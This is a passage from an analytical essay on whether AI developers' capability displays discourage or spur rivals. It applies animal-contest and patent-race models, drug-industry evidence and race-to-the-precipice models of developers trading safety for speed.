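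Much of a developer's computing serves paying customers and would still be worth buying if there were no race. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### Leads that last for weeks

In the sequential assessment game, more readings give a better estimate because the difference between the two animals stays the same throughout the contest. If each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 1, ten readings reduce the error of the estimate to 0.32. But if the difference also shifts between readings by a random amount with the same standard deviation, the error cannot fall below about 0.79 however many readings the animal takes, which is worse than it would get from two readings of a fixed difference.

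AI developers' strength shifts in this way, mostly upwards. By September 2026, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller "Flash" class. Its next model above that class scored 53 points on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was 23 points above Google's previous full-sized model. A rival judging Google by its public models in August would have thought Google was far behind.

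The top of the table then changed repeatedly. When the firm introduced a new version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points and Google's best model had 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, a new Google model took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Its lead lasted less than three weeks, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had both overtaken it by 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day Google released another model, its fourth in seven weeks by the firm's count. It scored 61, four points behind Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

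Developers hold models back, so some of these changes reflect release dates more than progress. This makes the public scores an even less reliable measure of who is ahead.

A single company's abilities can change just as fast. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Anthropic did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof. The proof appeared 102 days later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that, one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

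Computing power changes more slowly, so it might be a better sign of lasting strength. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less of it than OpenAI in 2025. But it also finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a company that began with half its rival's budget would catch up in about two and a half years. And Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in November 2026 despite its late start.

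Leads could last longer if AI took over most of the work of improving AI, because the company with the best model would then also improve fastest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus for investors as making this automation the company's central plan, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If leads did last longer, a display would better predict who will win, but a follower that believed this would also think it had one last chance to catch up.

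### What a display teaches a rival

A stag's roar reveals his strength to a rival without making the rival stronger, but an AI developer's display can also strengthen its competitors. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, model a company that has found a cheaper way to make a product. The company wants its competitor to know this, because a competitor that expects a strong rival will produce less. To prove it, the company has to disclose part of its method, which the competitor may then be able to use.

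Suppose the price of the product is 100 minus the total number of units the two companies make. The old method costs 40 per unit, and the new one, which no patent protects, costs 20. If the competitor thinks the innovator still uses the old method, the competitor makes 20 units and the innovator earns 900. If the competitor learned only that the innovator's cost was lower, it would cut its output to about 13 units, and the innovator would earn 1,111. But if the competitor also learned from the disclosure how to produce at 30 per unit, it would make 20 units again, and the innovator would earn 900, the same as if it had disclosed nothing.

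Anton and Yao find that when legal protection is weak, companies fully disclose their small inventions and rely mainly on secrecy for the very large ones. Some advantages would drive a competitor out of the market if it knew how big they were, but it stays when it has to guess. Using a companion model in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (2003), Anton and Yao conclude that stronger innovators disclose more than weaker ones, but only weaker ones disclose everything they know.

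A very large prize can also encourage secrecy. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, consider two companies that may each discover a technique that would speed up the rest of their work. If the prize is very large, and a company that kept the technique secret could probably still use it after a rival patented it, both companies conceal their discoveries. If secret users have weaker protection, the companies patent the technique and license it.

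These models suggest that a developer would reveal least when it had the most to reveal, which would make its strength harder for rivals to assess. But in Anton and Yao's models, a company can't prove its strength without teaching its competitor something, whereas AI developers often can. For example, a benchmark score reveals almost nothing about how a company trained its model, and a computer-checked proof reveals the mathematics but not the system that found it.

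A product that anyone can use is one of the most convincing displays, but it also gives away more. Denain and Wu describe how followers can study a leading model's behaviour or train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

If followers learn a lot from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate this share at 9.6% for OpenAI and, among Chinese companies, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, though it could be as low as 12.2% without the company's video models. Z.ai's hardly does, as it is only slightly above OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because they have only three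 companies and wide margins of error.

A rival can also benefit just from knowing that something is possible, because it can then spend heavily on the problem with less fear of wasting the money. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that others had solved two famous problems. The rumour was partly wrong, since those people had solved a related problem instead. Willison suggests that news of an unpublished solution might now be enough to make others spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

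Rivals can learn about a developer's strength even when it displays nothing. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs.

### Displays that pay for themselves

A capability display can bring a developer money to spend on the race, whereas roaring does not make a stag stronger. Anton and Yao's 2003 paper describes an earlier model by Bhattacharya and Ritter, in which a company about to enter a research race publishes some of its technical knowledge. Investors then lend to it on better terms, but the publication also draws more competitors into the race.

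AI developers raise so much money that even a small effect on investors would pay for most displays. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, then set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion. Each extra cent per share would bring the company about $8 million, so a display that cost $15 million would pay for itself if it raised the share price by two cents.

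It is much harder to show that a particular display has had this effect, because investors consider many other things. For example, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because the company was spending so heavily on computing while Anthropic was more disciplined. But OpenAI evidently thought its computing power would impress investors, since it drew their attention to its lead over Anthropic, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

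Customers respond to how models compare, too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz thinks growth was slow partly because customers disliked some of Anthropic's recent models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Skilled staff and governments presumably also notice who is ahead, so a developer that looks like the winner should find it easier to hire and to get governments to listen.

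A developer that wants to impress customers and investors would publish its results even if no rival ever backed down because of them. The number of displays is therefore not evidence that they discourage rivals. Developers also have reason to choose the results that customers and investors will find impressive, which may not be the most useful ones for a rival judging its chances in the race.

The money a display brings in makes losses easier to bear, so under Parker's assessor rule it gives a developer more reason to stay in the race. If the leader alone could raise money from its results, its followers would have more reason to leave. But if every developer can raise money from its latest model, they can all hold out for longer, and the race becomes more expensive. Retreating may also hurt a developer more than it would hurt a stag, because investors and customers can see that the developer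 has fallen behind.

### When there are more than two rivals

Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. A public display has the advantage of reaching every rival at once, whereas the stag Cassius had to fight his challengers one after another. But the display has to persuade every rival. If each of four followers independently had an 80% chance of retreating after a display, all four would retreat only 41% of the time.

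One follower's retreat can also give the other followers a reason to stay. With the earlier values of V = 100 and D = 20, a developer should continue if its chance of winning is above one in six, or 16.7%. Suppose the leader has a 40% chance and each of four followers has 15%. Every follower should then leave. But if one leaves and its chance is divided among the remaining developers in proportion to their own chances, the other three followers have 17.6% each and should stay. Each follower would therefore prefer another to leave first.

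When a developer retreats, its resources may also stay in the race. A retreating stag takes his strength with him, but a company can rent out its chips. Between May and October 2026, SpaceX, which builds its own models, agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion worth of computing through 2029, according to Forlini. SpaceX has not given up on AI, but a company that retreated could make similar deals with the leader, which might then move even faster.

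### When a cheap display could prevent the next round of spending

The best argument for displays is that most of the spending is still to come. Suppose a developer's spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's does, and call this year's spending 1. Last year's was ¼, the year before's was 1/16, and so on, so the total so far is 1⅓. Next year's spending will be 4, three times that total. In general, if spending grows by a factor of g each year, next year's will be g − 1 times everything spent up to now. A display that ended the race today could therefore save three times as much next year as the whole race has cost so far.

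A $15 million display would cost about 1/2,500 as much as a one-gigawatt data centre. If it had a 1% chance of persuading a follower not to build one, the expected saving would be $380 million. The follower would get most of that saving, but the leader might still want to make the display because it would face less competition.

However, the follower can save only money it has not yet committed, and developers commit money years ahead. According to Forlini, Anthropic has promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, including $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031. A developer with such contracts could still use the computing to serve customers instead of training larger models, or rent it to someone else. Axios reported in April that the industry could not buy enough computing to meet demand, so the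 developer would probably find renters. Renting it out would slow the race only if the renters were not racing too.

The lead must also last long enough to affect a follower's investments. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a follower deciding whether to build one needs to know who will be ahead over those years. First place on a benchmark can move between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within weeks, so a new high score from one gives the others little reason to cancel a planned data centre.

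Companies further behind can save more money by believing a display. When Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58 points in October, the best model from a developer of open-weight systems scored 46. A company that far behind, or one that has not yet tried to build a leading model, may still have most of the necessary spending ahead of it and few contracts to break. If it can make good profits from smaller models, a display that shows how far it would have to go, but not how to get there, could persuade it not to try.

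## When a rival's success discourages effort and when it spurs it

A display can save a follower money only if the follower responds by spending less. Economists have studied this response since the early 1980s, mainly with models of patent races, in which companies spend on research and the first to make a discovery takes the whole prize. They call it the discouragement effect when a company tries less hard because it has fallen behind. But a rival's success can also make a company try harder, and the models give fairly specific conditions for this.

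### How big a lead has to be

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race that is over as soon as one company has any lead, even a day. Two companies work on the same invention, and each one's chance of making the discovery depends on how long it has been working. The company that started first therefore stays ahead for as long as it continues. The prize is big enough for one company to profit from the research, but not for two.

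At first both companies lose money. Their prospects improve with experience, and the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on the leader won't quit, so the follower has to. Both companies can foresee this, so the follower quits at the beginning, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

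Animals in the assessor model behave similarly when V is 10 and D is 20, and any visible difference in strength settles the contest. In both models, the prize is too small to justify a fight between equals. If two companies could both expect to profit from the research, neither would leave, no matter how clear the lead was.

The follower also stays in the race if it has a chance of overtaking the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen by luck, for example, if the research has two stages and the follower happens to finish the first before the leader does. The follower is then ahead, and the former leader may drop out instead.

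Secrecy also makes leapfrogging possible. In another of their models, an invention takes a fixed number of steps, and companies see each other's progress one period late. In each period a company can take one step or, at more than twice the cost, two. Suppose one step costs 5, taking two in the same period costs 12, and the prize is 100. If two companies are level with eight or fewer steps to go, both will take two steps per period. A company that is two steps behind always drops out.

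A company that is one step behind may try to catch up before the leader notices. If the leader has three steps to go, the follower quits 96% of the time and otherwise takes two steps. The leader can't rely on the follower quitting, so it takes two steps itself 68% of the time. Doubling the prize to 200 makes companies that are level go at full speed from 16 steps before the finish instead of eight, but it doesn't help a follower that is two steps behind.

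The sooner companies see each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to make a follower drop out. If they could see it twice as quickly, a follower would drop out once it was more than half a step behind, and with no delay, any lead would be enough. This is the patent literature's best theoretical support for capability displays, because a display shows progress sooner. But a display has this effect only if it shows all of a company's progress, and AI developers keep their strongest models to themselves. Google's 23-point jump on the Intelligence Index with a single release is what Fudenberg and colleagues mean by leapfrogging.

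Other models of the period disagree about how much the follower matters. In Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage of the race, if at all. The follower's effect is more gradual when research outcomes are uncertain. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) has the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both companies speed up if the follower catches up.

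In a later experiment that shares its title with the 1987 paper, *Racing with uncertainty*, people followed these predictions only loosely. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and followers didn't give up as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the end, but this may be because players generally invested more as they progressed.

### A race with two breakthroughs

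Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, asks when a company would want to show its rival how much progress it has made. The model suits capability displays well because companies in it can prove they have made a breakthrough without revealing how. Kocourek's examples include SpaceX's rocket launches and a Samsung video of a folding phone.

Two companies each need two breakthroughs, and the first to make both wins a prize of 1. Each company chooses its effort e, the number of breakthroughs it can expect per year, so an effort of 0.5 means an average wait of two years for a breakthrough. Effort costs e²/2 per year. For simplicity, suppose that companies value later payoffs as much as earlier ones and that each can see the other's breakthroughs.

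If a breakthrough would raise a company's expected payoff by G, the company gains eG − e²/2 per year from effort e. This is highest when e = G, so a company's effort equals what its next breakthrough is worth to it.

The case where both companies have one breakthrough is the easiest to solve. Let u be the expected payoff of each. A second breakthrough wins the prize, so e = 1 − u. Each company's effort is worth e²/2 a year to it after costs, while its rival's effort threatens to take away u at a rate of e. These have to balance, so e²/2 = eu, which gives u = 1/3 and e = 2/3. The other cases follow from this one by the same method:

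| Company's position | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff after its next breakthrough | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company has a breakthrough | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Only the rival has one | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Only this company has one | 0.62 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Both have one | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

A company without a breakthrough cuts its effort by 30%, from 0.36 to 0.25, when it sees that its rival has made one, because its next breakthrough would now only tie the race instead of putting it ahead. A company that already has a breakthrough raises its effort by 76%, from 0.38 to 0.67, when its rival catches up, because it has lost a comfortable lead and could regain it with one more success.

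The discouraged company slows down but doesn't retreat, and it still wins about one race in five. Its slowdown reduces the two companies' combined effort only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.63. If the discouraged company then catches up, their combined effort more than doubles, to 1.33.

### Showing a breakthrough or hiding it

Companies can usually hide their progress. When they do, a company without a breakthrough grows steadily more worried that its rival has made one, and gradually reduces its effort even though it has seen no evidence of one. A company that has made a breakthrough also suspects that its rival has one, but this suspicion makes it try harder. A display therefore adds to a suspicion that was already affecting the rival's effort.

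Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that has none, but it makes the rival work harder if the rival already has a breakthrough or makes one later. It also puts the company that reveals its breakthrough at a disadvantage, because in this model no company reveals a breakthrough after its rival has done so. The rival then knows both companies' positions, while the company that revealed its breakthrough has to guess its rival's. If both have one breakthrough but only one has announced it, the silent company works harder and has better prospects.

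Which of these effects is strongest depends on how soon the rival is likely to catch up. Kocourek measures this by αr/v, where α is the cost of effort (1 in the table), r is the rate at which companies discount later payoffs and v is the prize. When αr/v is above about 0.17, breakthroughs are hard and a rival will probably stay behind for a long time, so a company reveals its success at once. Below about 0.11, companies never reveal it. In the table r was zero, so neither company would have revealed its breakthrough voluntarily.

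A bigger prize favours secrecy. With an effort cost of 1 and a discount rate of 20%, companies competing for a prize of 1 have a ratio of 0.2 and reveal their breakthroughs. If the prize doubles, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the companies hide their breakthroughs. A very large prize also favours secrecy in Kim and Poggi's model.

Between the two thresholds, each company wants to discourage its rival but would prefer the rival to reveal a breakthrough first. Companies therefore reveal a new breakthrough only some of the time, and less often as the race goes on, until they stop altogether. Kocourek compares this to a war of attrition.

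In one of Kocourek's examples, research costs one company half as much as its rival. The company with lower costs announces a breakthrough immediately, at least early in the race, and its rival never does. A company is also more willing to reveal a breakthrough when its rival believes the company may have a head start. So displays should come mostly from companies that expect their rivals to stay behind.

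Companies can also mislead each other by keeping quiet about failure. Kocourek cites work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu in which a company that abandons a hopeless project doesn't say so, because its rival may then waste money on the same idea. If AI developers do this too, their published successes give rivals a one-sided picture of which research is worth doing.

In Kocourek's model, companies always do better when they can choose whether to reveal their progress than when rules force them to. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, studies companies that compete to be the first to invest in a risky project, each with its own evidence about whether the project is any good. It reaches a related conclusion, that encouraging every company to disclose its evidence may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

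In Kocourek's model, companies hide their breakthroughs when the prize is large and rivals catch up quickly. The leading AI developers seem to be in that position, yet they publish a great deal because customers and investors, whom the model leaves out, give them a reason to. An AI company may therefore announce a result even when it expects this to make its rivals work harder.

### A safety warning that also shows progress

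A company can reveal its progress without meaning to. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence that AI can do something dangerous. Publishing a warning lets others prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning may conclude that the laboratory is ahead. Ding had in mind Anthropic's April 2026 warning about a model that could find serious software vulnerabilities.

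The rival's response depends on whether the lead is contestable, meaning that the rival can still gain by trying to close it. In Ding's numerical example, speeding up brings the rival a benefit of 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, speeding up also brings a loss of 3, which a confirmed danger raises to 6 because the rival would suffer in an accident too. After a warning, the rival therefore speeds up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced.

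Of the laboratories that find such evidence, 70% are advanced. If they all had to publish it, the rival would expect to gain 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 by speeding up, so it would always speed up. A capability display that proved the laboratory was advanced, without revealing any danger, would give the rival even more reason to speed up, because the gain would be 10 − 3 = 7.

If the lead is insurmountable, the same news discourages the rival. Suppose we swap the two values, so that speeding up is worth 10 against a laboratory that isn't advanced and nothing against one that is. The rival now expects 0.3 × 10 − 6 = −3 and keeps to its planned pace.

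When a lead is contestable, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others because they have more to lose if rivals chase them. In the example, an advanced laboratory loses 3 when a rival speeds up, while any other laboratory loses 1. Advanced laboratories therefore make up a smaller share of the laboratories that issue warnings than of those that could, which makes each warning weaker evidence of progress. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a silent laboratory may have found nothing or may have a lead to protect.

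A government might want to pay laboratories to issue warnings. Ding's example shows what would happen (some of the percentages follow from Ding's formulas):

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 1.725 | Subsidy of 3.25 | Subsidy of 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn when they find a danger | 3% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that warn when they find a danger | 5% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
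| Rival's estimate that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 60% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 11% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

As the subsidy grows, the rival becomes much more likely to speed up, but its estimate of the laboratory's progress hardly changes. The estimate stays at 60% because the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not at that level. If the estimate were higher, the rival would always speed up, and enough advanced laboratories would stop issuing warnings to bring the estimate back down. If it were lower, the rival would never speed up, and advanced laboratories would have less reason to keep quiet.

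A subsidy persuades more advanced laboratories to warn, which would raise the estimate, but the rival then speeds up more often and deters enough of them from warning to bring the estimate back to 60%. Once the rival is certain to speed up, it can't do so any more often, and the estimate begins to rise. The estimate stays exactly constant only if all rivals have the same costs. If their costs vary, the estimate rises a little with the subsidy, but rivals still speed up more often.

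Someone who checked only the accuracy of the warnings, or how advanced the laboratories issuing them were, would not notice that the race had sped up. A small subsidy still makes an accident less likely, because the extra warnings lower the risk by more than the extra racing raises it. When the subsidy exceeds 4.2, the warnings make an accident more likely than it would be if nobody could issue them.

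Letting laboratories report confidentially helps a great deal. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the example with a subsidy of 3.25, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report a danger use it. The chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. The rival's estimate after a public warning is again 60%.

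Ding has no data on how often AI companies speed up after a warning, and Ding's numbers are only illustrative. The direction of the effect depends on assuming that advanced laboratories have leads worth chasing. Ding mentions two other recent papers, by Kocourek and Kováč and by Shao and colleagues, in which companies reveal their progress to discourage their rivals.

### Learning that something can be done

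A rival's success is also evidence that the goal is achievable. According to Ding, in the model of Shao and colleagues (2026), a milestone encourages rivals by showing that the project is feasible and discourages them by showing that the company is further ahead, and companies disclose it when the discouraging effect is stronger.

Suppose a developer thinks a new method has a 40% chance of working, and that if it does work, the developer has a 50% chance of finishing first. Its chance of winning is then 20%. A rival demonstrates an early version, and the developer becomes 95% sure that the method works. If the developer still thinks it has a 30% chance of finishing first, its overall chance of winning rises to 28.5%, and it has more reason to invest than before. If the demonstration shows that the rival is so far ahead that the developer has only a 10% chance of finishing first, its overall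 chance falls to 9.5%.

*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) finds that whether a rival's success discourages or spurs effort depends on how similar the two companies' projects are. In the paper's model, a company with a new technology (the leader) can announce, without giving technical details, that it has applied for a patent. If its rival (the follower) is working on something fairly different, the follower learns little from the announcement about its own chances of success, but it does learn that its product might infringe the patent, and it may give up. If the projects are very similar, the leader's success makes the follower optimistic about its own, and it invests.

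The evidence for this model comes from American companies' press releases about their patent applications. Companies announced more of these applications in industries where rivals' research had less in common, as the model predicts. This shows how companies choose to disclose, and only indirectly how their rivals respond. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the follower in this model backs off partly for fear of a patent, whereas a benchmark score gives its owner no legal right to stop anyone.

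The leading AI developers do very similar work, since they all train large models on similar kinds of chips and data. In this respect they resemble the companies that an announcement encourages in the model. A developer that sees a rival's AI model prove a famous theorem learns that an AI model can do it, and the developer may well have a similar one.

A rival's success can also change what kind of work a company does. In Kim and Poggi's model, a company can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose development takes an average of ten years with the old technology and two with the new one, which takes an average of five years to find. Both companies begin by looking for the new technology, because that route takes seven years on average instead of ten.

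If one company finds the new technology, the other has a one-in-seven chance of winning if it keeps looking, and a one-in-six chance if it goes straight to development with the old technology. It therefore abandons its research and rushes the product. The follower doesn't slow down when its rival takes the lead, although the model assumes that it can't leave the race. An AI developer could similarly drop slow research that would have improved its later models and release what it has.

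### What drug companies do

Drug development is the best place to test these ideas, because companies register their clinical trials and often compete to treat the same disease. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual projects to see how companies responded when a competitor disclosed that it had started an early-phase trial. Starting such a trial signals partial success, like the first breakthrough in Kocourek's race.

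Companies invested less in an area of medicine when a competitor with strong research disclosed that it had started a trial there, and more when a weak competitor did. The effects also varied with the company's own strength and with how relevant the disclosure was to its work.

This is close to what the models predict. A company may see little chance of beating a strong competitor that already has a drug in trials. When the competitor is weak, its trial still suggests that the area is promising, and the company may think it can catch up. However, Zhang didn't assign trials at random. Strong and weak companies may start trials in different circumstances, such as how crowded the area already is, which could explain some of the difference in investment.

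A 2007 US law also required drug companies to publish detailed designs and outcomes of clinical trials. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), Hsu, Lee and colleagues found that companies suspended significantly more of their ongoing drug projects after the law passed.

Trial results include failures, so this may not be a large-scale case of the discouragement effect. A company may drop a project because a competitor's similar drug didn't work, which would save it money without changing who was ahead. AI developers may be missing this benefit, since public displays seldom show what a model failed to do.

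*Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* finds that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a drug company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. Kocourek's companies also say nothing once a rival has revealed a breakthrough, but drug companies may have other reasons for silence, such as results that look poor beside those of the approved drug.

### The side that a close AI race falls on

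In most of these cases, a company's response depends on how its rival's success changes the value of its own next step. The company tries less hard if that step would still leave it behind, and harder if the step could put it in front or if it has just learned that the step is possible. The size of the lead matters, and so does how quickly the follower could close it. A two-step lead is enough to end the race in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, whereas in Ding's model a company speeds up when it learns that a rival is ahead, as long as the lead is contestable.

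Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough for displays to spur them on. First place among their public models changed hands several times in the autumn of 2026, and any of them could reasonably expect its next model to take the lead. Their projects are similar, and all three apparently believe the prize is large enough to compete for even against two strong rivals. In the patent models, each of these conditions makes a follower less likely to back off. A company that is far behind or hasn't yet entered the race resembles the drug companies that stayed away from strong competitors.

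This conclusion may not hold for AI, because patent races have a finish line and the AI race may not. Kocourek cites work by Johannes Hörner on a race that never ends, in which the leading company earns money for as long as it stays ahead. Competition in that race isn't always fiercest when the companies are closest. If AI is mainly a business where the best model earns the most until a better one replaces it, two evenly matched companies may not compete quite as hard as those in Kocourek's race.

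A more serious problem is that a discouraged company may still race hard. In Kocourek's model, the loser only misses out on the prize, but an AI developer or its government may believe that losing would leave it much worse off than if there had been no race. Suppose that the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. The difference between winning and losing is twice as large, so every effort in the table doubles. A company that sees its rival make the first breakthrough still cuts its effort by 30%, but only to 0.50, which is more than the 0.36 that each company put in at the start of the original race.

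## Whether knowing the gap between rivals makes them more careful

In the patent models, a company that races harder only spends more. An AI developer can also speed up by cutting testing and other safety work, and an accident could then harm its rivals and everyone else. Displays that saved developers money but led them to cut safety work could easily do more harm than good.

### A race that a careless team can win

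*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

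A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so it can expect at most slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader is therefore worthwhile if

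s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

So the leader risks losing if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e. It has no reason to go lower, because it already wins at Δ/e. Its safety level is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1, which is the result in the paper.

With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70%. With a gap of 0.9, the chance is 10%. Animal contests are likewise expected to escalate furthest when the rivals are nearly equal.

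The follower doesn't become more careful in this example. Its equilibrium safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0 when e is 1, however large the gap is. The follower loses the race, so its carelessness never causes a disaster, but it would win if the leader took any more precautions. A wider gap makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions and still win.

### Why not knowing can be safer

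Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rival's. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. A strong team is probably ahead, so it has less need to sacrifice safety.

Suppose the two capabilities are 1.9 and 1.6. If each team knows only its own, the leader's safety is 0.95 and the chance of a disaster is 5%. If the teams then learn that the gap is 0.3, the chance rises to 70%. But if their capabilities are 0.9 and 0, learning the gap helps. The leader's safety rises from 0.45 to 0.9, and the chance of a disaster falls from 55% to 10%.

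We can use the paper's formulas to average over all possible pairs of teams when e is 1:

| Highest possible capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, so precautions affect the result less when capabilities vary more. As this variation grows, disasters become rarer in every column, but more slowly when teams know both capabilities. A careless winner is possible only when both teams are weak if each team knows just its own capability, but if they know both, the winner is careless whenever their capabilities are close, even if both teams are strong.

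With less enmity, knowing both teams' capabilities can be safer. If e is 0.5 and the highest possible capability is also 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 67% when each team knows both capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

In the table, teams are safest when they don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about their own work, and a capability display lets them learn about a rival's. In this model, displays therefore tend to increase the danger when enmity is high and capabilities vary a lot.

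### When the better team can lose

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is higher by L wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mL)),

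where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever its score. As m grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Their equations give the following chances of a disaster when enmity is 1 and both states know the gap in capability:

| Decisiveness | How often a score lead of 0.3 wins | Equal capability | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.9 |
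|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| 5 | 82% | 60% | 55% | 24% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 71% | 27% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 70% | 10% |

When luck matters a lot, dropping precautions does little to improve a state's chances of winning, so even equal rivals are careful. As luck matters less, close rivals quickly give up safety.

When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are close compete harder, while states that discover they are far apart compete less. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (how strongly a score lead determines the winner) is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a score lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time.

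Public knowledge doesn't always do much harm, even in a very decisive race. For the values in that example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which don't include luck, give about a 49% chance of disaster whether or not the capabilities are public.

"Compete less" may describe only the leader. With a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 1, two equal states both choose a safety level of 0.40. With a gap of 0.9, the leader raises its level to 0.91 while the follower lowers its own to 0.26. A state benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, so a state that expects to lose has little reason to take them.

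Lower enmity can also make the follower more careful. Without luck, and with an enmity of 0.5, the follower's safety level equals the gap until the gap reaches 0.5. Up to that point, a follower that doesn't much mind losing is safer the further behind it is.

### How decisive the AI race is

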